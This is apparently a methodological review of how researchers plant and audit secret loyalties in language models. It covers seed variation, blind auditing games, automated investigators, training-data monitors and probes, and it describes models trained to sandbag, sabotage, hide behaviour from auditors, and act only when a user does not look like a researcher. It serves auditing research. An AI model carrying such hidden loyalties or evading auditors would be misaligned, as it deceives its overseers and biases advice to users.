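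Of the seven such tests bookxd ran on this model, only the one for the regulated industries from training gave a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. If none of the details had an effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. A second version of the test for those industries gave a net change of +8, with p = 0.077. The agreement between the two versions is some evidence of a real effect, but neither result is convincing on its own.

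A McNemar test also can't establish whether a preference exists. A model that picked Quillory on every prompt, whatever the user's industry, would never change its choice between paired prompts, so the test would show only that its choice didn't depend on the added detail. The loyalty would be visible in how often the model picked Quillory.

### Liking the principal or caring about its stakes

Even a reliable preference leaves open why the model favours the principal. A model might have a fixed habit of choosing Quillory, or it might choose Quillory because doing so benefits the company. In LoyalLens, 2vane tries to separate these with a regression on choices between two options:

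y = α + βm + γc.

Here y is the log-probability margin in favour of the principal's option. The project's public summary describes α as valence, or how much the model likes the principal, and β as the model's sensitivity to the stakes. It doesn't define m or c. The description of β implies that m is how much the principal stands to gain. The measure's name, the Principal Exchange Rate, suggests that c is the cost of favouring the principal, which would make γ the change in the margin per unit of cost.

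Two imaginary models illustrate the difference, assuming that favouring the principal has no downside. The first, with α = 1.5 and β = 0, makes the principal's option about 4.5 times as probable as the rival's, whether the decision is about a free coffee or a large contract. The second, with α = 0 and β = 1, is neutral when the principal has nothing to gain, but makes the principal's option about 20 times as probable as the rival's when m reaches 3.

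Now suppose γ is −1 for both models. The first favours the principal until the cost exceeds 1.5, however much the principal stands to gain. The second accepts one more unit of cost for every extra unit of gain, so it has something like an exchange rate between the principal's interests and everyone else's.

2vane compares the regression results for the loyal model and its control, because a sensible adviser without a loyalty may also give more weight to larger benefits. The loyal model was favorable toward the principal but did not treat the principal's stakes as a reason to act, a pattern 2vane calls "valence-not-reason". 2vane reports the same pattern in a second small model, SmolLM2-1.7B.

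This may describe these models accurately, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning generally produces liking without concern for the stakes. The training changed about 120 answer tokens to favour the principal. If those answers favoured it equally at low and high stakes, the model should have learned a fixed preference. Models with fewer than two billion weights may also be poor at using quantities in a prompt. If the model ignored losses to users as well as gains to the principal, a β near zero would be weak evidence about its loyalty. Testing how it responds when a user or a rival has more to gain would help distinguish these explanations.

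Whether a preference alone counts as loyalty depends on the definition. A model that always recommends Quillory advances Quillory's interests, even if it would do the same when Quillory had nothing to gain. If someone deliberately planted that preference and kept it secret, it meets the definition in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. It does not meet Lamerton and Roger's definition of a narrow loyalty, which requires the favouritism to appear only under the activation condition. A preference that did appear only under that condition could meet their definition even if it didn't depend on the principal's stakes. One form of loyalty in *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* involves working out what the principal wants and promoting it even against other people's interests, so a fixed preference for a name would not qualify.

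It seems reasonable to count liking as a loyalty when the question is whether advice is biased, since a hospital that buys the wrong software is just as badly off whether or not the model was pursuing a goal. But liking is much weaker evidence that a model would look for new ways to help its principal. The distinction also affects testing. A model with a fixed preference will show it in trivial choices, where tests are safe and need few resources. A model that responds only to the stakes could appear neutral in all of those choices and still favour its principal when a large contract depends on its advice.

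## Repeating the training with different random seeds

One of bookxd's loyal models picked Quillory on 35 of 59 neutral prompts. If bookxd had trained it again on the same conversations with a new random seed, the new model might have picked Quillory on 25 of those prompts, or on 45. Measurements on a single trained model can't show how much this count varies between seeds.

### Four sources of variation

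An experimenter can repeat a test of loyalty at four levels, and the result may change at each.

| Source of variation | What the experimenter does again | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | Puts the same prompt to the same model | Prompt, model, training data and recipe |
| Prompts | Puts new prompts to the same model | Model, training data and recipe |
| Training seed | Trains a new model on the same data | Training data and recipe |
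| Training data | Generates new conversations to the same specification, then trains on them | Recipe |

Suppose an experimenter generates D training sets, trains S models on each, puts P new prompts to every model and collects A answers to each prompt. The variance of the overall average is then

σ²(data)/D + σ²(seed)/DS + σ²(prompt)/DSP + σ²(answer)/DSPA.

With only one trained model, D and S are both 1, so adding prompts shrinks the last two terms but not the first two. Running a thousand prompts measures that model more precisely, but it still provides only one observation of the training recipe.

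Suppose that changing the seed typically moves a model's Quillory share by 10 percentage points. With a true share near 50%, testing one model on 59 prompts gives a total standard error of about 12 points. Testing it on 1,000 prompts only reduces this to 10. Training four models and testing each on 59 different prompts reduces it to 6, with fewer than a quarter as many answers to grade as the 1,000-prompt test.

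One model is enough if the question is about that model, such as whether an auditor should approve a particular chatbot. But the claims that refusals in the training data make a loyalty more selective, or that an auditing method catches loyalties of a certain kind, are about a training recipe, so they should be tested on several models trained with different seeds.

The size of the seed effect can depend heavily on what the experimenter measures. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing the seed of a 35-billion-weight model affected the results more than any change to the data or recipe did. Across three seeds, the share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, yet all three models consistently reasoned in Greek. A loyalty could have a stable activation rate and an unstable detection rate, so finding that one is stable doesn't show that the other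 is.

A seed usually controls both the initial weights and the order of the training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied these separately, training five small language models for each comparison. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Varying either one alone produced most of the spread, at least for the loss of models trained from scratch. It's less clear whether this holds for a loyalty added by fine-tuning.

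### The false alarm in the One-Sided Gates control

bookxd trained the matched control for the vendor models with three different seeds. One of the three runs showed a statistically significant condition on its choice of Quillory, although nobody had planted one. bookxd's conclusion is that "one seed is not a measurement". That is good advice, but the false alarm is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because bookxd also ran a lot of tests.

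The published results for the control contain five comparisons. If changing the seed had no effect and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. For 15 comparisons across three models, it would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

The real figure is probably lower, partly because bookxd used exact McNemar tests, which count the prompts on which an edit flips the model's choice. With few flips, these tests give false alarms less than 5% of the time. The published p-values imply 6, 11 and 12 flips for three of the control's comparisons. With 6 flips, only a 6–0 split in either direction is significant, which happens by chance 3.1% of the time. The false alarm rate is 1.2% for 11 flips and 3.9% for 12. The other two comparisons have p-values of 1, so the number of flips is unknown and the rate could be anywhere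 from zero to 5%.

Together, these figures give a false-alarm chance of 8% to 17% per model. If the other two runs had similar numbers of flips, the chance of at least one false alarm across the three models would be 22% to 43%.

All five comparisons also use the same unedited prompts as their baseline, so if a model happens to pick Quillory unusually rarely on those prompts, every edit will seem to raise Quillory's share. False alarms therefore tend to occur together in the same model, which makes any given model less likely to have one. Even so, multiple testing could easily have produced bookxd's result.

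Seed variation could also have produced the effect, because one training run may have learned by accident to treat a group of users differently. bookxd's models always give the same answer to the same prompt, so the disagreement is about whether the flagged model would show the effect on other prompts or only on the 59 that bookxd used.

Three kinds of data would help to settle this:

- **The p-value of the false alarm.** A value of 0.04 would be unremarkable among 15 tests, while a value below about 0.003 would be hard to put down to the number of tests.
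- **The flagged model's answers to several hundred new prompts.** If the effect reappeared, it would be a real feature of that model. If it vanished, the original prompts were probably to blame.
- **More control runs.** Among 20 runs, testing alone should flag about two or three. If one run in three really does go wrong, about seven would be flagged.

Whatever its cause, the false alarm shows roughly how far a control can move. On 59 prompts, the smallest significant result is a 6–0 split, so the flagged run must have shifted by at least 10 percentage points. The repeated-data model, the first of three seeds, rose by 16.9 points, which may be no larger than the control's shift. This is another reason to doubt that the model responds to the regulated industries from its training.

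The drop of 37.3 points in the varied-data model is much stronger evidence. Its p-value of 0.00003 would remain significant after correction for a thousand tests, and the drop is nearly four times the smallest shift that could have triggered the false alarm. But the p-value only accounts for the choice of prompts, so it doesn't show how large the drop would be with another seed.

### How much each extra seed helps

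With n training runs, the usual 95% interval for the average result is

mean ± t × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation across runs and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer runs. The table gives the half-width of this interval, along with the p-value of a two-sided sign test when every run shows an effect in the same direction.

| Training runs | Half-width, in standard deviations | Sign-test p if all runs agree |
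|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.002 |

Going from three runs to five halves the width of the confidence interval. Three runs that agree in direction are weak evidence, since they would agree by chance a quarter of the time if there were no effect. An interval from three runs can still exclude zero if the average effect is more than 2.5 times the standard deviation across seeds, but this assumes that results are roughly normally distributed, and three runs are too few to check that.

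*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports the result for every seed. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to change its preference between two grammatical constructions, using five seeds per condition. In the condition meant to strengthen the preference, the scores rose by 0.76, 0.68, 0.84, 0.71 and 0.66. The 95% confidence interval for the mean increase is 0.56 to 0.96 with the first three runs and 0.64 to 0.82 with all five.

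The control's scores changed by +0.05, +0.01, +0.06, −0.02 and +0.04 across the five seeds. If the experimenters had stopped after three seeds, they would have seen a small positive effect every time. The fourth change was negative, and the interval from all five, −0.01 to +0.07, includes zero.

Some experimenters summarise results across seeds by majority vote. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes comparisons across several seeds as rare because of their cost. It labels a model's bias as positive, negative or neutral according to the most common result among three seeds. This is a reasonable way to label a bias, but it doesn't show how reliable the label is. If a training recipe had no consistent effect and each run came out positive or negative at random, three runs would still always produce a majority.

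### Seed practice in published studies

Lamerton and Roger trained seven models, each with a different configuration, and report no repeat runs. Their interval of 63% to 76% for the main 7B model's activation rate therefore accounts for variation from the choice of conversations but not from the training seed. This matters most for small differences, such as the nine percentage points between the highest and lowest activation rates of the three diluted models, since training the same configuration three times with different seeds might produce as much variation.

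Their finding about refusals is more secure. The six models trained on refusals differed in size or dilution, but all had an activation selectivity of at least 97.5%, compared with 78% for the one trained without them. Six configurations aren't a substitute for six seeds, but it would be surprising if seed variation barely affected those six models yet lowered the seventh by about 20 points.

xero91 lists no repeats either. The ten pairs of loyal and control models do amount to repeated evidence that the recipe can plant a loyalty to someone. They are much poorer evidence about any one principal. The two models loyal to ideologies activated in 50% and 92% of conversations, and the gap could come from the ideology, the seed or the small number of test conversations.

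In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) repeated part of their experiment. They used seven methods to train small models to state false facts about baking cakes, and ran each method with three orderings of the data. They then measured how often each model stated a false fact on 435 relevant prompts. Pooled across the seven methods, the standard deviation between orderings was about 2.1 points. The sampling error of each measurement was about 2.2 points, so the ordering had little or no detectable effect. The models' scores on tests of their internals were also mostly stable.

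These repeats cover less than a full change of seed. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted all of the models' weights, so they had no random adapter weights to vary, as there would be in most secret-loyalty experiments. They also acknowledge that their methods rarely detected the cake behaviour in the models' internals, and scores that are always low have little room to vary. When they changed how they produced the training data for another behaviour, the internal scores shifted considerably. That is a bigger change than regenerating data to the same specification, but it suggests that changing only the seed may miss an important source of variation.

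The paper also reports a "noise floor" for some of its measurements. To calculate it, the researchers used the judge meant for one behaviour to score models trained for the others, then took the top of a 95% interval based on those scores. The floor estimates how high a model can score without having the behaviour. It doesn't measure the spread between seeds, which is how much the score of a model with the behaviour would change if someone trained it again with a different seed.

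In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) used more seeds to study sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They applied three training methods to each of three base models, with five seeds per combination, and added one prompted model for each base, for a total of 48 models. They then tried to restore each model's hidden ability by editing its activations at a single layer.

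For models trained by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the edit worked in 25 of 30 runs. It worked in only three of the five fine-tuned Mistral models, so an experimenter who had trained just one would have had a 40% chance of concluding that the method fails on Mistral. For the third training method, which scrambles the model's internal representations, the edit failed in all 15 runs, and seed variation is very unlikely to explain that. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95% Wilson interval for three successes in five is 23% to 88%. For the fine-tuned Llama models, where the edit worked all five times, it is 57% to 100%, so the true success rates for the two base models may not differ.

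### Using a small budget

Most participants in Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026) understandably didn't train each model several times, since they had only one weekend. But a team with enough compute for 12 training runs will usually learn more from two configurations with six runs each than from 12 configurations with one run each. The obvious choice is six loyal models and six matched controls, with each pair sharing a seed. The team can then calculate the difference within each pair, and if all six differences have the same sign, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.03.

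If training data is easy to generate, each pair should also get its own new training set. By the variance formula, using six training sets with one seed each divides both the data term and the seed term by six, whereas using six seeds on one training set divides only the seed term. The team then can't tell whether the data or the seed caused the variation, but this rarely matters when the goal is to find out whether a recipe works.

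The team should choose its main comparison before looking at any results. For the vendor models, this could be how much more often users in regulated industries get Quillory than users in unregulated ones. A single comparison has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but five uncorrected comparisons could raise it to 23%. The team can report the other four as exploratory results, or test all five and require a p-value below 0.01 for each.

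It also helps to decide in advance what to do with runs that fail. Tan and colleagues only included a trained model if its accuracy fell by at least 20 points when it was supposed to sandbag. This makes sense when testing a way to restore hidden abilities, since a model that hasn't learned to sandbag has nothing to restore. But someone who applies such a rule when training models to have secret loyalties should report how many runs failed it. Otherwise, a training method that works one time in three will look completely reliable.

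A run can also produce too little data to count for or against the original result. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) reports three further seeds for one of its detectors. One reproduced the original result, while the other two produced only three to nine usable cases when the test required ten. The experimenters rightly called those two runs uninformative rather than contradictory.

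Finally, adding seeds may widen the published interval. *CleanScore* (2026), which tests a way of auditing benchmark scores, repeated four of its training runs with three more seeds each. The interval, originally 50% to 113%, became slightly wider because it now included seed variation. A reviewer had also noticed that an earlier version of the analysis treated test questions shared by several models as though each model had its own. The same mistake would be easy to make with 59 prompts and six models, which give 354 answers to only 59 different prompts.

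## Auditing the model from outside and searching its training data

The tests described so far relied on an experimenter who knew which principal and which condition to try. An auditor of a real model knows neither, so a fair test of auditing has to hide both from the auditor, a practice called blinding. Experimenters have to decide who knows the truth, what the auditor learns beforehand, how many guesses the auditor gets, and who judges them. Published audits differ on all of these, so their success rates are hard to compare.

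### Blind auditing games

Marks and colleagues set the pattern for these audits in 2025. One team trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training and to hide that it was doing so. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four found the objective. Those three could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. One team's failure is weak evidence that access made the difference, but it is consistent with another result from the same work, cited by Lamerton and Roger, that direct questioning never revealed the objective under realistic conditions.

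The game used a single model with a real flaw, so no team could wrongly flag a benign one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave auditors five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on tests. The team that trained the models could give them harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to draw suspicion. The three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their activations. To win outright, they had to assign at least 90% credence to sandbagging for each model that sandbagged and at most 50% for each benign model. They also had to support every claim of sandbagging with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

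The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly, catching one sandbagger but missing the other and flagging all three benign models. After another 80 person-hours, this time with permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Taylor and colleagues call the second result worse than chance, but tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time.

In the first phase, the auditors flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three of the others. If these rates were accurate, a flag would be evidence that a model was not sandbagging. A model with a 10% prior probability of sandbagging would have only a 5% probability after being flagged. Five models are far too few to estimate these rates, but the result shows how easily harmless oddities can mislead an auditor.

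Auditors did much better in a game described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign models. Petri, the automated auditing tool, generated about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who normally does this job for Anthropic reviewed the results and identified all five models correctly within two hours. Someone who knew only that there were three saboteurs would guess all five correctly one time in ten.

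Petri's own reports and average scores exposed just one of the three saboteurs. Petri had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was hard to spot among thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A narrow loyalty would be even easier to miss in an average. These saboteurs were also easier to find than a narrow loyalty would be, because nobody had trained them to hide and some openly destroyed files.

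### What the auditor knows beforehand

Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditor knew, which they call the affordance level. At each level, they tried five techniques on each model and collected 30 replies per technique. They asked the model directly, supplied the opening words of its reply, supplied the opening of what looked like its private notes, had it continue plain text outside the chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation.

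| Affordance level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any technique and model | Rate across all techniques, three main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 17% | 3–6% |
| 5 | Level 2, plus both | 33% | 5–17% |

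The zeros at the first three levels cover 3,150 replies from seven trained models, but those replies came from at most 150 handwritten prompts, reused across all the models. The zeros are therefore stronger evidence that these prompts fail than that all prompts would fail.

Surprisingly, knowing the activation condition didn't help. The instructions that Lamerton and Roger gave Petri at level 3 suggest one reason. They divide the condition into three parts, and the last is evidence that the situation is real and that the user isn't a researcher testing the model. Someone who asks a model about its secret loyalties looks like a researcher, so direct questions were unlikely to trigger the behaviour. They could still produce an admission, although the training data had never shown the models discussing their loyalty.

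Petri could get around this by posing as an extremist, but at level 3 it had to come up with the right politician unaided. Human annotators found no loyal behaviour in Petri's conversations at any of the first three levels.

The 17% at level 4 is five replies out of 30, all from asking the 7B model directly. Adding the activation condition at level 5 raised that model's overall rate from 3% to 13% and the 32B model's from 6% to 17%, but left the 1.5B model at 5%. Some of these rates may be too high, because more detections are listed than passed the hand check. Lamerton and Roger exclude level 5 from their main results because, they argue, an auditor who already knows both facts is only confirming a loyalty.

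Even with full knowledge, at level 5, Petri brought out loyal-looking behaviour less often in the three main models than in the untrained 1.5B model. On the three models trained with diluted data, it succeeded in 3 of 20 runs on one and in none on the other two. Those same three models showed the loyalty in 55% to 65% of prepared conversations, so how often a loyalty appears can evidently differ widely between sets of conversations written to meet the same description.

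### Invented confessions

An auditor's leading question can make a model with no secret loyalty confess to one. Language models continue text in plausible ways, so if a reply begins with an admission that the model secretly serves someone, a plausible continuation will name somebody.

Lamerton and Roger guard against this by counting an admission only if it identifies the politician, the kind of user and the behaviour. Their judge also ignores any words the auditor supplied. An admission that the model would protect the politician from threats does not count, because that is a different loyalty from the planted one.

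This standard excludes most confessions that are right by chance, but it also discards useful leads. Suppose a trained model, asked whom it serves, named the right politician in 8% of replies and the untrained model never did. If none of those replies described the activation condition, the detection rate would be zero, even though the auditor had learned the most useful fact about the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger don't report how often each name came up. They could compare the names given by trained and untrained models without running new conversations or deciding whether any single confession was genuine.

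The standard is also easier to meet at higher affordance levels. At level 2 the model has to supply all three details itself, while at level 5 the auditor already knows two of them and can put them in the prompt. These hints may explain some of the rise in detection, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, since the three untrained models produced no qualifying admission in 450 replies at level 5.

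### The cost of trying every combination

An auditor who knows neither the principal nor the condition could test every plausible pair. With 100 principals, 30 conditions and 20 conversations per pair, this takes

100 × 30 × 20 = 60,000 conversations.

Running the same conversations on a control model doubles the total to 120,000. With 2,000 principals, the top of the range estimated earlier, a search would need 1.2 million conversations even without the control model.

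Lamerton and Roger say that brute-force search over even a moderately broad set of possibilities is computationally prohibitive. That claim seems too strong for a large AI company. If each conversation cost ten cents, including judging, 120,000 conversations would cost $12,000. The price would matter much more to an independent researcher.

A wide search also produces false alarms. Suppose pairs with no real loyalty show loyal-looking behaviour in 5% of conversations. Among 3,000 such pairs, about eight would show it in at least five of 20 conversations by chance. Raising the threshold to eight conversations would remove nearly all of these false alarms, but a real loyalty that activated in 40% of conversations would fall below it about 42% of the time.

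Searching in two rounds would be more efficient. The auditor could run five conversations for every pair, then 20 more for each pair with at least one hit. On the same assumptions, about 680 wrong pairs would reach the second round, bringing the total to roughly 28,600 conversations. The auditor would have an 8% chance of discarding the right pair in the first round.

Searching for some loyalties takes far fewer conversations. When a model recommends one vendor from a list, a single conversation tests every vendor on the list, so 30 conditions need only 600 conversations. This doesn't work for Lamerton and Roger's models, because each extremist in their conversations supports one particular politician.

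Listing the conditions to test is harder, since almost any feature of a conversation could be one. Someone who varied the user's age, nationality and politics could run all 60,000 conversations without testing whether mentioning a hospital changes the model's behavior.

### An automated investigator

AI agents can repeat an audit many times, whereas human auditors are scarce and can't repeat one once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours.

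For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues built an investigator from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They told it that someone had planted a behaviour in the model being audited and asked it to find out what. The investigator chats with the model, takes notes and tests hypotheses until it has written 25,000 tokens, then narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. A larger Claude model, given a description of the true behaviour, judges whether any guess matches. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each of the 56 models with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

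| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Results of Petri's standard conversations | 30.9% |
| Batches of prompts with the opening of a reply supplied | 51.6% |
| Batches of prompts for the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

In the three best tools, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques succeeded only 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than chat alone. The investigator often ignored the techniques, and it didn't use text continuation at all in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

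The Petri results steered the investigator towards false leads. With these results, it tested the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used the tests to pursue ideas from Petri. It identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60.

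The 58.0% success rate for text continuation comes mostly from the models trained on documents describing their own behaviour. The tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of these models, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained them not to confess. The overall average therefore implies a rate of about 31% for models trained on demonstrations. The gap makes sense, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce parts of them when it continues plain text. On the hardest models, which learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

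Lamerton and Roger's models also learned from demonstrations, so 31% is the fairer figure to compare with their results. It is still far above the zeros they reported, but many AuditBench behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every conversation. An investigator has far fewer chances to notice a loyalty that appears only with a rare kind of user.

Sheshadri and colleagues plot the results for their four models with a secret loyalty to Russia but don't state a success rate in the text. Their March 2026 post about the benchmark lists this loyalty among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out at all. They developed their tools on 12 models, including two of these four, so the tools might do less well on a loyalty that their designers had never seen.

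Another AuditBench behaviour may be a better guide to finding conditional loyalties. Some of the models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through chat alone, but when it could have the model write the user's messages, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. The models repeatedly invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator tested how the models treated such users. One of these models reproduced the kind of user in its training conversations even though training had updated it only on the assistant's messages. A software adviser trained on conversations with hospitals might likewise invent hospital managers.

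### Ten guesses and a clean model

Giving the investigator ten guesses makes it easier to succeed by listing common faults. Flattery, deferring to users who are wrong and self-promotion are familiar chatbot problems and three of AuditBench's 14 behaviours. If the judge accepted those descriptions, an agent that submitted the same list every time would score 21% without contacting a model. The score might be lower, because the judge's instructions reject vague guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues don't report this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 35.5% for chat alone came from investigation.

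The baseline matters less when comparing tools, because the investigator had ten guesses with each. It also matters less for unusual behaviours. An agent listing common chatbot faults would be unlikely to include a preference for Russia's interests, so a correct guess of that preference is stronger evidence that the investigator found something.

Experimenters could report success with one, three and ten guesses, or grade each answer separately. In *WaXup* (2026), a model answers 50 questions about itself, and a grader checks whether each answer identifies the planted behaviour. Grading each answer shows how often the correct description appears, whereas success with ten guesses only shows that it appeared at least once.

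AuditBench's investigator would probably accuse a clean model of having several planted behaviours, because its instructions state that a planted behaviour definitely exists and encourage it to finish with close to ten candidates if the evidence supports them. Wrong guesses carry no penalty, so the success rate would not reflect these false accusations.

To measure false alarms, experimenters need to include clean models and accept "nothing found" as an answer. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) includes one clean control among its eight fine-tuned models, but a single model can't give a reliable false-alarm rate. Better ways of eliciting confessions need this check too. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter that makes models describe their own hidden behaviours. With the adapter attached, AuditBench models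 that did not sandbag claimed to do so in 15.8% of their replies.

A simple check would be to run AuditBench's investigator 16 times on the original Llama model and compare its guesses with all 14 behaviours. If it reported flattery in 10 of those runs, reporting it in 12 of 16 runs on a trained model would be weak evidence that the model had been trained to flatter.

Ten guesses are still a reasonable first stage of an audit, and they are misleading only if the auditor treats them as its conclusion. Testing each guess in 20 conversations with the suspect model and 20 with a control would take 400 conversations, far fewer than trying every combination.

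### Searching the training data

An auditor with access to the training data can look for a loyalty without questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each of their diluted datasets and rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5. They then checked how many of the conversations rated 5 were poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of which poisoned | 95% interval for the poisoned share of top ratings |
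|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | 36–92% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 23–88% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) | 6–79% |

The percentages fall steadily, but the counts are too small to show a trend. If the monitor were equally precise on the first and last datasets, a split at least as unlikely as the observed one (5 of 7 versus 1 of 3) would occur about half the time.

A better reason to expect precision to fall is that, if the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, false alarms would soon outnumber real finds as the poisoned share shrank. In each sample, the monitor gave its top rating to exactly two innocent conversations, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. The three samples together should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations, and it gave nine of them the top rating, or roughly 40%. At those rates, in a million conversations of which 1,000 were poisoned, the monitor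 would flag about 400 poisoned ones and 20,000 innocent ones.

Lamerton and Roger argue that even at the lowest share, one flagged conversation is enough to trigger an investigation. But at these rates a clean dataset would also trigger one. They don't report running the monitor on clean data, though that comparison would take little effort.

Counting the names in all the flagged conversations could make the principal stand out, even though only one flag in 50 was correct. The 400 poisoned conversations would all concern the same politician, whereas the 20,000 false alarms would presumably cover many subjects.

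Many of the poisoned conversations also encouraged extreme action, which made them easier for this monitor to detect. A conversation in which a chatbot recommends Quillory to a bank looks ordinary, so a monitor that rates conversations for concern would probably miss it. An auditor would be more likely to find the preference by counting how often the chatbot recommends each vendor to each kind of customer across the whole dataset.

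### Predicting a preference before training

Some preferences can pass into a model through training data that looks innocent to both people and language models. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict such effects without training the model. They run the original model on the training examples, record its activations at the last token of each one, and average them. They then ask the original model a question such as what its favourite animal is, and change its activations while it answers:

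new activation = ordinary activation + α × average from the training data,

where α sets the strength of the change. If the model now names pandas more often, they predict that training on the data would make it favour pandas.

These are their results for Qwen3-14B, an open model, on four datasets that people and language models had screened for any visible connection to the favourite. Each figure is the share of answers that named the favourite.

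| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o flagged none of the datasets. The new method predicted the right direction for three, but it badly underestimated the preference for Reagan and predicted that the preference for New York would rise, when it nearly vanished.

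The New York result is less damaging than it looks, because training on an ordinary dataset reduced the city's share even further, to 0.8%. Most of the drop therefore probably came from fine-tuning in general, and the biased data left a slightly stronger preference for New York than the ordinary data did.

Wang and colleagues tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result, so the predictions probably look more accurate than they would with a value fixed in advance. Their datasets consisted entirely of biased examples, and they leave mixed datasets to future work. If only 3% of the examples carried the preference, its contribution to the average would be about 3% as strong, and the method might miss it.

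Prediction is much faster than fine-tuning. On one GPU, it took about 450 seconds for the panda and New York datasets, compared with 2,519 and 1,708 seconds for fine-tuning. The auditor still has to ask about the right principal, and for a conditional loyalty the question would also have to meet the activation condition. But the auditor has to compute the average only once per dataset, so testing another principal or condition only requires asking the model a few more questions.

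## Detecting the loyalty from the model's internals

An auditor who can't see the training data may still have the model's weights, and so can examine its activations. Questioning the model fails when the auditor can't guess the principal or trigger the loyal behaviour. But the training that planted the loyalty may have slightly changed the activations on every prompt, even an unrelated one such as a request for a recipe. If so, the auditor could find the loyalty without triggering it.

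### Linear probes and AUROC

A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns a model's activations into a single score. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

The experimenter fits the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples, so that activations from a loyal model tend to score higher than those from a control. The smallest Qwen model that Lamerton and Roger used represents each token with 1,536 numbers at each layer. The example below uses only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of zero.

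| Model | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | (3, 1) | 5 |
| Loyal | (2, 1) | 3 |
| Loyal | (2, 2) | 2 |
| Control | (2, 0) | 4 |
| Control | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Control | (0, 1) | −1 |

Experimenters usually report a probe's performance as its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen loyal example scores higher than a randomly chosen control example. In the table, the loyal example scores higher in seven of the nine loyal-control pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Random scores would give about 0.5, and 1.00 means that every loyal example outscores every control example.

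AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an auditor needs one to reach a verdict. With a threshold of 1.5, the probe in the example would catch all three loyal activations and wrongly flag one of the three from the control.

### The LoyalLens probe

For LoyalLens, 2vane gave the same prompts to the loyal model and its matched control, then fitted a probe to tell which model each activation came from. The probe's AUROC was 1.00, even on prompts unrelated to the principal.

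2vane contrasts this with the 0% detection rate in Lamerton and Roger's audits when the auditor didn't know the principal. The project's description presents both results as involving the same threat and model family, with only the auditor's access changed. But the planted loyalties and the auditor's task also differed. Lamerton and Roger planted harmful behaviour on behalf of a real politician, while 2vane used a harmless invented principal. Lamerton and Roger's auditors also had to investigate a model without labelled examples, whereas 2vane fitted the probe on the same two models it had to tell apart.

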